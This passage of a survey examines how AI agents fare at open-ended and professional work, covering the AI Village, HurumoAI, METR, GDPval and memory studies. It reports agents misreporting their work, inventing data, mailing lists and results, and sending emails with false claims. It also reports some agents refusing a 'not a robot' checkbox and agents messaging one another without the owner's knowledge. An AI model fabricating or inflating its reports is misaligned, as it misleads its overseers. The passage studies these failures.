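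Nobody has opened a similar shop with a human manager to compare with Luna's. Many new shops lose money in their first months, and a person selling candles and board games while paying $7,500 a month in rent might have lost as much as Luna. Publicity also skews the results in Luna's favor. According to its website, Andon Market appeared on the front page of The New York Times, which an ordinary gift shop can't count on. A fair comparison would need a second shop with the same budget, a similar rent and similar publicity, which may be impossible to arrange.

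Andon Labs could make a cheaper comparison without opening another shop. Each month, before Luna places its orders, Andon Labs could give an experienced shopkeeper from another neighborhood the same sales records, supplier prices and staff reports, and ask for a list of what to buy. It could then stock some products from each list, with equal money and shelf space, and compare the profits after a few months. If the shopkeeper's choices consistently earned more, knowledge of Cow Hollow couldn't explain the difference, since neither the shopkeeper nor Luna had more of it. To find out how much local knowledge is worth, Andon Labs could add a third list from somebody who has run a shop on Union Street for years.

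## Agents given open-ended goals: the AI Village and AI-staffed startups

Luna and Mona each had a specific kind of business to run, but agents in the AI Village often start with only a one-sentence goal, such as raising as much money as they can for charity. AI Digest, a project of the nonprofit Sage, has run the Village in public since April 2025. Each agent uses a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and has its own computer, email and internet access. The agents talk in a group chat and decide for themselves what to do first, whom to contact and when they have finished.

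### Memory, visitors and organizers

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the scaffold. The prompt contains the latest screenshot of the agent's computer, recent events, and the agent's memory, a text it has written itself. After about 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep, then starts a new session without the old events. When the memory grows too long, the agent has to shorten it. An agent can search the chat history for something it left out, but only if it realizes that something is missing. Binksmith says an agent sometimes leaves out that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again.

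At first, viewers could join the chat. They helped agents that were stuck, sent them on errands and sometimes tricked them. The organizers closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025. By June 2026, the organizers usually sent one message to start a goal and one to four more during the week. Agents need the organizers' approval before contacting a stranger.

These are the results of five goals:

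| Goal | Hours run | Agents | Result | Human help | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raise money for charity, April–May 2025 | 66 | Four at a time, led by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $1,984 | Viewers gave advice and money | Writing documents instead of fundraising |
| Hold an event for 100 people, May–June 2025 | 48 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, others | 23 people came | Organizers ended the search for a venue | Hunting for an invented mailing list |
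| Run competing merchandise stores, June–July 2025 | 31 | Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Winner made $126 profit | An organizer's details for identity checks | Trouble using the store software |
| Raise money for charity again, April 2026 | 93 | Claude Opus, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, others | $510 | Donations, but no viewers in chat | Advertising mostly to other AIs |
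| Pursue a separate goal each, July–November 2026 | 742 | 22 at the start | Claude Opus 5 disproved about 480 conjectures | Outreach approval and a changed goal | Repetitive output and invented results |

The hours come from AI Digest's timeline, where language models write the summaries and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.

### Two fundraisers

Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet the clear top performer of the first fundraiser. Claude set up a donation page, ran a Twitter account and sent out a press release. Other agents spent much of their time on progress trackers and reports, until the organizers urged them to do something else. Reddit suspended o1's account for being a bot.

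An agent can know general facts about a job and still fail at it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank the donors because thanked donors are more likely to give again. It wrote the email, then made up an address to send it to without checking whether it had the donors' addresses. A person had to explain that the address didn't exist and that no debugging would help.

A year later, stronger models spent more time fundraising but raised only about a quarter as much, so the hourly rate fell from about $30 to $5.50. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, mainly blames a smaller audience, since viewers had given most of the money in 2025. Viewers could no longer talk to the agents, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. This explanation is plausible, and it means neither total is a good measure of fundraising skill.

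But the agents directed most of their promotion at other AI agents, which rarely have money to donate. On ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The organizers' rules may have encouraged the agents to focus on other AIs. By then the organizers had told agents not to send unsolicited messages to people, and under the rules Binksmith describes, contacting outside AIs needs no approval. A human fundraiser who couldn't write to strangers would struggle too.

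The agents also underestimated their target. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports that they raised $510 from 17 donors and that the benchmark was eight times higher than they had thought. If the benchmark was the 2025 total, they thought they had to beat about $250.

### An event and a mailing list that didn't exist

After the first fundraiser, the agents chose their own next goal, which was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the organizers asked them around day 20 to stop looking for a venue and pick a park. o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

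o3 then invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file with that name, and made an empty one. All four agents then tried to recover the missing names. The search cost each of them more than eight hours, about a sixth of the time the Village spent on the whole goal. More agents did not mean more checking, because each one treated the others' belief in the list as evidence that it existed.

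Still, 23 people came to the event on June 18. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* credits the agents with creating the story, slides, website and sign-up form, and with recruiting a host.

In June 2026, AI Digest gave some of the newer agents a similar goal, along with help from Larissa, an experienced event organizer who was on call during office hours. Its instructions allowed her to challenge the agents' plans or suggest alternatives. She could supply both local knowledge and judgment, so a better second event wouldn't show that the models had acquired either.

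### Competing merchandise stores

Of the 2025 goals, the merchandise contest was the closest to running a business. Each agent opened an online store through Printful, which makes and ships products for other sellers, so the agents had no stock to manage. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* says that viewers fooled the agents with stories about surging "squirrel stocks". Claude Opus 4 won by publishing many promotional articles, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made eight sales with heavy discounts. Opus 4's $126 was about $4 per hour of the contest, before model fees.

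The agents learned only afterward that they had been selling T-shirts in a single size. AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025) attributes this to their not understanding Printful's interface. Noticing the problem doesn't require retail experience, since anyone who has bought a T-shirt knows to look for the size. The agents would probably have noticed it much sooner if they had tried to buy one of their own shirts.

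Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble. Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product because it kept clicking in the wrong place. The timeline's statement that it never listed one is probably wrong, because the title of Gemini's own account, *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, contradicts it.

### Four months of separate goals

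In July 2026, the organizers gave each agent its own goal and told it to achieve as much as possible. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 made its first merchandise sale within 90 minutes, whereas Gemini had earlier spent two weeks misclicking.

Claude Opus 5 produced the most useful work, disproving about 480 mathematical conjectures, mostly by finding counterexamples with a computer. It had been making word puzzles until late July, when a person called george moved it to mathematics, and it had seven disproofs by the evening of the same day. A counterexample can be checked in minutes, whereas a puzzle business has to find out whether anyone wants its puzzles, and Opus 5's system for tracking referrals had never worked.

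GPT-5.6 Sol's goal involved trading on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. On November 4, it reported an overnight profit of about 88 units. Four minutes later, after a full audit, it reported a loss of 98. The first figure came from a feed of payouts, which omitted 20 bets that had paid nothing. A shop agent that counted sales but not refunds would make the same mistake. Sol corrected the error without help, but anyone who read only the first report would have thought the trading was profitable.

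### Which weaknesses faded

Tekofsky's 2025 retrospective describes large improvements within one year. o3 often imagined having a phone or a budget, while GPT-5.2 had not done so. Gemini 2.5 Pro became convinced that it was trapped and published a plea for help, but Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks. The later record is less encouraging, especially on how well agents decide what to work on.

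**False reports.** o3 used to fill gaps with made-up data and then forget it had done so. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists in two weeks, most of which contained false statements. When the organizers searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning, they found only 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did. An owner therefore can't expect to catch most false claims by reading an agent's reasoning.

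The problem continued in 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 counted seven comments from software maintainers as successes, although the comments had never been posted. After Claude Opus 4.8 found this, DeepSeek cut its own score from 98.2 to about 30. DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from 2025, but the much newer Gemini 3.8 Flash also cited results that didn't exist yet.

The agents did get better at catching one another's mistakes. Opus 5 regularly retracted its own claims and asked other agents to challenge them. In one case, two agents that read its code found defects that four others had missed when they only ran it. Agents can check a proof by reading it, but to check a claimed partnership with a charity, they have to contact the charity.

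**Lost context.** Agents now keep more useful records but still ignore them. In May 2026, the organizers gave the agents a day to improve their memories. AI Digest's *Improve your memory!* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 realized it had sent duplicate feedback despite a rule in its memory to check for duplicates, and concluded that "rules in memory don't run themselves". GPT-5.5 then wrote a script that blocks a message until the agent fills in a short checklist.

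Opus 5 had the same weakness in September, when it announced a false disproof after ignoring a lesson in its own notes. Agents in YC-Bench similarly wrote down sensible rules and then broke them. A script was better than notes at stopping Opus 5 from repeating old work. By mid-October, the script had caught it 46 times returning to problems it had already solved.

Memory can also distort facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro sensibly listed some discussion threads to avoid because agents there were repeating themselves. When it shortened its memory, it turned the list into a warning about "context collapse within the simulation". It would then have read that warning at the start of each session. The agents also shared a false belief about website permissions for about a year, according to AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)*.

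Of the agents' weaknesses, poor judgment about what matters seems to have faded least. In November 2025, most agents were debugging software left over from an earlier goal when they should have been blogging. *The Best Lack All Conviction* notes that the newly arrived Claude Opus 4.5 kept to the blogging goal and answered its readers. But in the 2026 fundraiser, GPT-5.4 busied itself with repeated searches of the Village's history. By November 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had made 122,729 web pages about animal welfare, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had recorded more than 54,000 "jobs".

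The instructions were partly to blame, because telling an agent to maximize something encourages it to produce large amounts of it. But the mass production continued even after the organizers asked the agents in August to check whether their work served their goals.

Some of the evidence for progress is also a count of output. Tekofsky points out that Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, compared with eight by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025* says that only six of the agents' 52 exhibits were visible on the museum's public site. Opus 4.5 was clearly faster, but visitors would hardly have benefited from its speed.

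**Trouble with computer interfaces.** Newer models click more accurately, and many now avoid clicking by writing code. In one week of 2025, the agents couldn't reproduce 48% of the software bugs they had reported, which suggests that many of these reports came from the agents' own mistakes. GPT-5.2 still lost a day to interface problems on YouTube's site for creators in July 2026. Other obstacles have little to do with skill. Websites block bots, and some Claude agents refused to tick a box saying "I am not a robot".

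Agents also remain poor at judging whether people want to hear from them. In December 2025, the organizers asked for acts of kindness, and agents sent unsolicited thank-you emails. Willison describes one recipient who did not appreciate the email he got. The organizers introduced the approval rule because agents overestimated how much their messages would help people, and in late 2026 they were still rejecting requests. They did approve, within three minutes, a request from Claude Opus 5.5 to tell a researcher about duplicated rows in a table, which is more useful to him than praise.

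### HurumoAI, a startup staffed by agents

Journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, which was closer to an ordinary company, and followed it in his podcast, *Shell Game*. *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that Ratliff shared the role of chief executive with an agent called Kyle, while other agents ran technology, sales and marketing, and human resources. Their main goal was to create an app. Ratliff also hired a human intern and made Megan, the marketing agent, the intern's supervisor.

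The agents built the app, and Scientific American notes, somewhat critically, that they also became good at writing LinkedIn posts. According to Shell Game's episode notes, the company launched in the season's last episode and was looking for new ways to finance itself. The app and the launch show that agents can produce what a startup needs, but not that customers will pay for the product. Ratliff's role also makes it hard to say how much of the company the agents ran.

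The agents invented backstories and lacked memory, according to a summary of Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2025). These two faults can reinforce each other. An interview with Ratliff on Clearer Thinking raises the question of what false selves an agent can create when its memory is a growing log. If an agent tells a caller it went to Stanford, and the log keeps the conversation, the agent may later read the claim as a fact about itself.

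The interview also discusses why agents need triggers to start working and conditions for stopping. An agent that waits for a message does nothing until one arrives, however urgent the work is. Once agents start messaging each other, every reply can trigger another, and the conversation may go on long after it stops being useful. HurumoAI's agents talked to each other without Ratliff's knowledge, and Kyle signed up for a webinar without being asked.

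### What open-ended projects can show

Wiblin (2026) groups the Village with simulated vending machines and Andon Labs' café and shop, and considers these odd experiments the best attempts so far to measure how AI copes with messy work. Like Project Vend, they can expose failures that a benchmark designer would be unlikely to test for, such as four agents spending a day looking for an invented mailing list.

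The Village can also show what agents do when nobody assigns them a task. When they could choose their own goals in October 2025, they made art, news digests and bots that used NASA data. During a similar period in early 2026, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays in one day about how groups of AIs fail. This suggests that agents tend to make things before looking for people who want them, which is a bad habit for running a business. But these agents had no bills to pay, and they might behave differently if they did.

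The format is much less useful for comparing models. The Village usually has only one copy of each model, and that copy's memory can affect everything it does afterward. Gemini 2.5 Pro had recorded so many interface errors that it may have come to expect them, and a fresh copy might have behaved differently. Agents also affect one another. Tekofsky reports that in a few experiments, one agent working alone did about as well as the whole Village, so the strongest models might do better alone.

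The scaffold is less likely to explain the failures, at least for Opus 4.5. The organizers ran a second copy of that model in a scaffold based on Claude Code for four months and saw no major difference in competence. Specialized tools could still help a lot, for example by letting an agent list a product without clicking through a website.

The two AI Village fundraisers shared a goal, but they don't allow a clean comparison of models because the audience, the rules and the number of agents also changed. HurumoAI provides even less basis for comparison because it is a single company that a journalist built for a podcast, which needed eventful material.

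AI Digest has released more than a year of Village transcripts, so researchers can now count how often particular mistakes occur. The counts would depend on what researchers treat as a separate error. When o3 invented the mailing list and three other agents believed it, for example, a researcher could record one error or four.

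## Bounded professional work: task lengths, freelance projects and office tasks

Agents in the AI Village often had to decide what to work on and when to stop. Most tests of professional work fix both in advance. The agent gets a request, sometimes with a folder of files, and has to hand in something that a person or a program can judge. These tests cover only part of a manager's job, but researchers can give many models the same tasks and compare the results with a professional's work, which is nearly impossible with a real shop.

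### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do its tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them earn bonuses for succeeding and for being quick. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary average. An agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

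chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50% whatever β is. At the 80% horizon, (t/h)^β equals 1/4, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes fit a β of about 1. On this curve, it has about a 33% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one. Ord's half-life model gives about 6% for the four-hour task, so estimates for long tasks depend heavily on the choice of curve.

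The human times are also uncertain. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, only 286 of 558 human attempts at the two longer sets of tasks succeeded, and METR ignores the failures when it calculates a task's length. This probably underestimates the length of long tasks, and therefore what models can do. METR calculated a horizon of about 1.5 hours for the people, although it paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. METR thinks this is too low, because its payment scheme encouraged people to give up early.

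### From one hour to at least 16

| Model | 50% time horizon | Which estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | January 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | After the March 2026 correction |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | May 2026 |

The January figures come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new tasks raised Opus 4.5's estimated horizon from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following noisy data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 could be as low as 4 hours 16 minutes.

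Neither change is large compared with the rise from one hour to 16, which is four doublings. METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its January update put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. To locate a model's 50% horizon, it needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time, and few of its tasks are long enough for Mythos Preview. The model's figure of "at least 16 hours" is therefore a lower limit, and these tasks can't show whether the next model reaches 20 hours or 60. Mythos Preview was still the latest model on METR's tracker in August 2026.

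Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models from 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between human time and difficulty. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive. The rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less affected because it took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty increased more steadily.

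### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. These are some of the differences it lists, with examples from a shop:

| Feature of real work | How often METR's tasks have it | Example from a shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited resources | Rarely | Cash for next week's order |
| Mistakes with lasting costs | Very rarely | Paying for stock that nobody wants |
| Conditions that change on their own | Seldom | A supplier raises its prices |
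| Other agents to work or compete with | Never | Staff, rivals and suppliers |
| Success that a program can't score | Never | Whether a customer will come back |

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such features to find out how much they matter. A task's messiness score is the number of features it has. The average was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. METR estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Controlling for task length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

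A real shop would probably score at least 10 for messiness. Extending METR's line to that score would put the success rate about 55 percentage points below the rate for an average task. An agent with a 50% chance of success on an average task would then have a chance below zero, so the line can't continue that way, and METR has no tasks messy enough to show what happens instead.

METR found no sign that models improved more slowly on messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier group. This is some evidence against messiness being a fixed limit for models, at least within the range METR tested. How much messiness lowers success is less certain, because METR chose features it expected to cause trouble for models.

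People can also misjudge what a model will find messy. METR took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, replaced the file names with meaningless ones, and removed a hint from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the score of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The hint had mentioned an "AR report", but the file used the name "ARA report". When o1 had the hint, it often searched for the hint's exact phrase, found nothing and guessed, whereas it searched more broadly without the hint.

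### How much insiders know

METR's human times come from people new to the project. To measure how much this matters, METR gave several issues from one of its own software projects to outside contractors and to the project's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, which required adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor 93 minutes. The models METR tried, all from 2024, never completed it in about 30 attempts.

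The models' results matched the contractors' times much better than the maintainers' times. If the same ratio applied to longer work, a task that takes a contractor 16 hours would take an insider between about 53 minutes and 3.2 hours. However, the ratio comes from only four issues, and the difference is probably smaller for METR's regular tasks, which METR designed to need little background.

This comparison shows that context is valuable, but the missing context was not necessarily tacit. Contractors often didn't know the project's tools, while the models knew the tools but seemed to struggle with the project's larger context. Both groups could read the code, so some of what they lacked was available in writing. A maintainer's sense of where a bug is likely to be may be tacit, but METR didn't separate tacit knowledge from context that was written down.

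### Why 16 hours of software is not 16 hours in charge

Much of running a shop consists of jobs that take a few minutes, such as answering a supplier or changing a price. METR would count a day of these as many short tasks rather than one long one. It treats solving 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split up the problems.

A shop's jobs can't be divided so easily, because they share one bank account and one storeroom. The agent has to remember on Monday that rent is due on Thursday. It also has to notice which jobs need doing, whereas METR's tasks come with instructions and clear criteria for success. A 16-hour horizon on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent will check the bank balance before it orders bread.

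A 50% success rate is an average, so the chance of success can vary from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner could safely hand over the tasks it always completes, but would first have to find out which ones they are.

An agent's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons for economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent with a 16-hour horizon for software could have a ten-minute horizon for another kind of work.

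### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on work that people had mostly done for pay. They recruited 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. These samples and some projects from other sources gave them 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

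The agent gets the brief and input files supplied by the professional who did the job, so it should have everything it needs. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

At launch, the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly small jobs, since the professionals' work on them had cost $1,720, about 1.2% of the $143,991 total.

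Scores have risen quickly since. The Decoder reports 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, then 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.1% for Claude Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8%. Both figures amount to 38 or 39 projects. The July 2026 tests used stronger scaffolds than the earlier tests, so the more than sixfold increase in eight months is not due to the models alone.

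The failures at launch were often basic:

| Problem | Share of the agents' work |
| --- | --- |
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

A piece of work could have several of these problems. One agent made an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. Agents did best on audio editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building from several angles or playing a game.

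### Office tasks with full instructions

Agents came much closer to professionals in OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another test from October 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The main results come from 220 of these, on which experts from the same occupation compared the agent's work with a professional's without knowing which was which.

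Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the professional's or better. Win rates were 39% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do better. The human experts who graded the work agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

Many of GPT-5's mistakes had nothing to do with professional knowledge. Over half of the PDFs it made contained black squares in place of characters. Prompting the model to convert each page to an image and inspect it eliminated the squares and, together with other general advice, raised the win rate by 5 percentage points. In a separate review of GPT-5's losing work, reviewers judged the work unfit for use in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it insulted a customer or recommended fraud.

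Checking the work also uses up most of the time saved. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the experts, who took 404 minutes per task on average. But an expert needed about 109 minutes to review the result, and 61% of the time would have to do the task over. The expected total is about 360 minutes:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360

That saves the expert 44 minutes, or 11%. Patwardhan and colleagues note that the calculation leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which would matter a great deal to a business owner.

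They also tested GPT-5 with less context, cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out what it needed to know.

This is direct evidence that context matters, since the underlying work stayed the same. But the researchers removed only information that someone had already written down, so the test provides no evidence about tacit knowledge. It also lacks a human comparison. A second group of experts given the short prompts might have done worse too, particularly when they had to guess the format.

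### A firm with colleagues to ask

Agents in *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) have to find much of the context themselves. They work in a simulated software firm, where they browse internal websites, write code, run programs and message coworkers played by language models. The firm has its own services for project management, code, chat and file storage, and a program gives agents partial credit for each stage they complete (*TheMCPCompany*, 2025).

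The best agent completed 30% of the tasks on its own. Xu and colleagues concluded that agents could do many of the simpler tasks but not the difficult, long ones. Agents have become much better at using software since then.

The coworkers can supply local knowledge, such as who is responsible for a project. They are less useful for testing whether an agent can learn from an experienced person, because a language model playing an engineer doesn't have the engineer's years of practice.

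Agents still seem to struggle to finish whole jobs, even when success is easy to check. On a newer test, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of 122 professional tasks and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. Gemini's overall score was higher, at 77.4%, presumably because it completed large parts of many tasks it failed.

### When people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use agents on real projects, where a person can correct the agent. It reports that during the previous six months, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on complex tasks.

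METR's agents work without such help. If β is 1, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete a six-hour METR task about 73% of the time. OpenAI's figure doesn't contradict this, since it covers different models and messier work.

The figure is imperfect because OpenAI relied on an AI classifier to identify successes and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. An intervention also doesn't mean that the agent would have failed without it. A researcher may have corrected a serious mistake, added a fact that the agent couldn't have known, or changed her mind about what she wanted. Only the added fact would be evidence of missing context, and OpenAI doesn't say how common each kind of intervention was.

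### Does missing context explain the scores?

If missing context were the main problem, agents should do best on tests that supply the most of it. The early results don't follow that pattern:

| Test | Where the context comes from | Best early result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | The prompt and files | 47.6% as good as a professional or better |
| Remote Labor Index | The brief and files | 2.5% as good as a professional or better |
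| TheAgentCompany | Internal websites and coworkers | 30% of tasks completed |

GDPval has the highest scores and the Remote Labor Index the lowest, although both give the agent what it needs. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference.

Freelance projects take longer, which explains part of the gap. The median task takes five hours in GDPval's main set and 11.5 hours in the Remote Labor Index. If GPT-5 succeeds on 39% of five-hour tasks, METR's curve with a β of 1 predicts about 22% at 11.5 hours, and the half-life model predicts about 11%. Both estimates are rough, but they are so far above 1.7% that task length can't explain the whole gap.

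The most likely causes are visual work and file formats. GDPval includes many documents and spreadsheets, while the Remote Labor Index has more animation, architecture and product design. A model that can't detect that the building it is designing has changed shape will fail even with a complete brief. The projects also stayed the same during the later rise to about 16%, so better models and scaffolds must have been responsible, not extra context.

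Tacit knowledge could still explain some of the poor-quality work. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed lists of criteria but found that a design could meet them and still fall below professional standards, which suggests that part of the standard is hard to put into words. But people don't need a designer's training to reject a childlike drawing, so many of the early failures were too crude to be evidence of missing taste.

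Researchers could help separate taste from the ability to produce the work by showing a model its own design beside the professional's, unlabeled, and asking which one a client would prefer. If the model usually chose the professional's, it would have at least some of the relevant judgment, and the problem would lie in making or checking the design. If it couldn't tell them apart, a lack of taste would be a more plausible explanation, assuming it could see the images properly.

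The better evidence that context matters comes from comparisons that keep the task the same, such as GDPval's test with shortened prompts and METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers. Both suggest that an agent can perform much worse when it lacks facts that someone in the firm could have told it, but they don't isolate the effect of knowledge that nobody could have written down.

These tests also leave out much of the work where tacit knowledge should matter most. GDPval excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that high scores on such self-contained tasks wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole digital profession. The Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see whether a change brings in more visitors,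 all of which a shop manager does every week.

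## What helps: memory, procedures, division of labor and training

If a shop agent learns in March that a supplier pads its bills, it still needs to know this in June. By then the original message has probably left the context window, so the scaffold has to keep the information in some other form.

One method, which developers call compaction, is to summarize the conversation when it nears the limit. The model writes a summary, and the scaffold deletes the original messages. The model then continues working from the summary, without any details the summary left out.

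Another method is to save facts outside the context and search them later, but the agent won't see facts that the search misses. For example, a note saying "Hansen charges for empty crates" may not come up when the agent is about to order milk.

An agent can also keep a file of lessons. After each task it reviews what happened and updates the file, which it reads before the next task. Lessons are shorter and more general than records, but they can be wrong.

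### Memory systems against a plain transcript

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on sequences of related problems. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about a database that has obscure column names and stores some prices in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries, so remembering the database's quirks improves its score. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

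To separate learning from general ability, the researchers also ran each system without any memory of earlier problems:

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. These are the results for GPT-5.4, averaged over six kinds of task:

| Memory | Gain | Cost per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
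| Mem0, which searches saved facts | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full transcript | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex, which compacts long conversations | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which keeps a file of lessons | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| A notepad the model rewrites | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

None of the dedicated memory systems clearly beat the plain transcript, and ACE cost more than three times as much. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the transcript outperforms these systems, which is too strong for Mem0, since it matched the transcript. The test sequences had only tens of problems, though. An agent running a shop couldn't rely on a full transcript for long, because a year of business would overflow the context window.

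Agents showed some of their clearest learning on sales forecasting, the task closest to running a shop. With memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by the third problem and stayed better, while its results without memory kept fluctuating. On a task about disease studies, no system found the hidden pattern, and coincidental correlations seemed to mislead the agents. Such correlations are common in shops too. If sales jump in a week with both a new window display and a street festival, an agent could easily credit the display.

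### How a wrong lesson survives

Suppose the invented café's agent throws away 90 loaves on the holiday and writes, "Mondays are slow, order 30." The next Monday it orders 30 loaves and sells them all. It can't sell more than it ordered, so its sales record now seems to confirm the rule. Even if someone deletes the note, the agent may see 30 loaves sold every Monday and write the same rule again.

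Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They tested three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Each agent built up its memory over ten rounds, then attempted new tasks with the memory frozen. Averaging the nine combinations of model and task gives these success rates:

| What the agent kept | Average success |
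| --- | --- |
| Nothing between tasks | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with guidance written for one task and then discarded | 59.9% |

In the cleanest comparison, adding lessons to records lowered scores by about four points. The weakest model, Llama-4-Scout, was hurt most, losing 8 to 13 points on each kind of task, while Gemma-4-31B, the strongest of the three without memory, gained on two kinds. Better models may write better lessons, though three models are too few to establish that. The winning method also chose what kind of guidance to write for each task, so discarding the guidance may not explain its whole lead.

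Original records also mattered most in *RecMem* (2026), which tested recall of long conversations. Removing them cut the score from 81.10 to 51.88, while removing the episode summaries cut it only to 79.94. This supports Patel's worry that summaries lose too much, but it also suggests that keeping the originals largely solves the problem when the experience exists as text.

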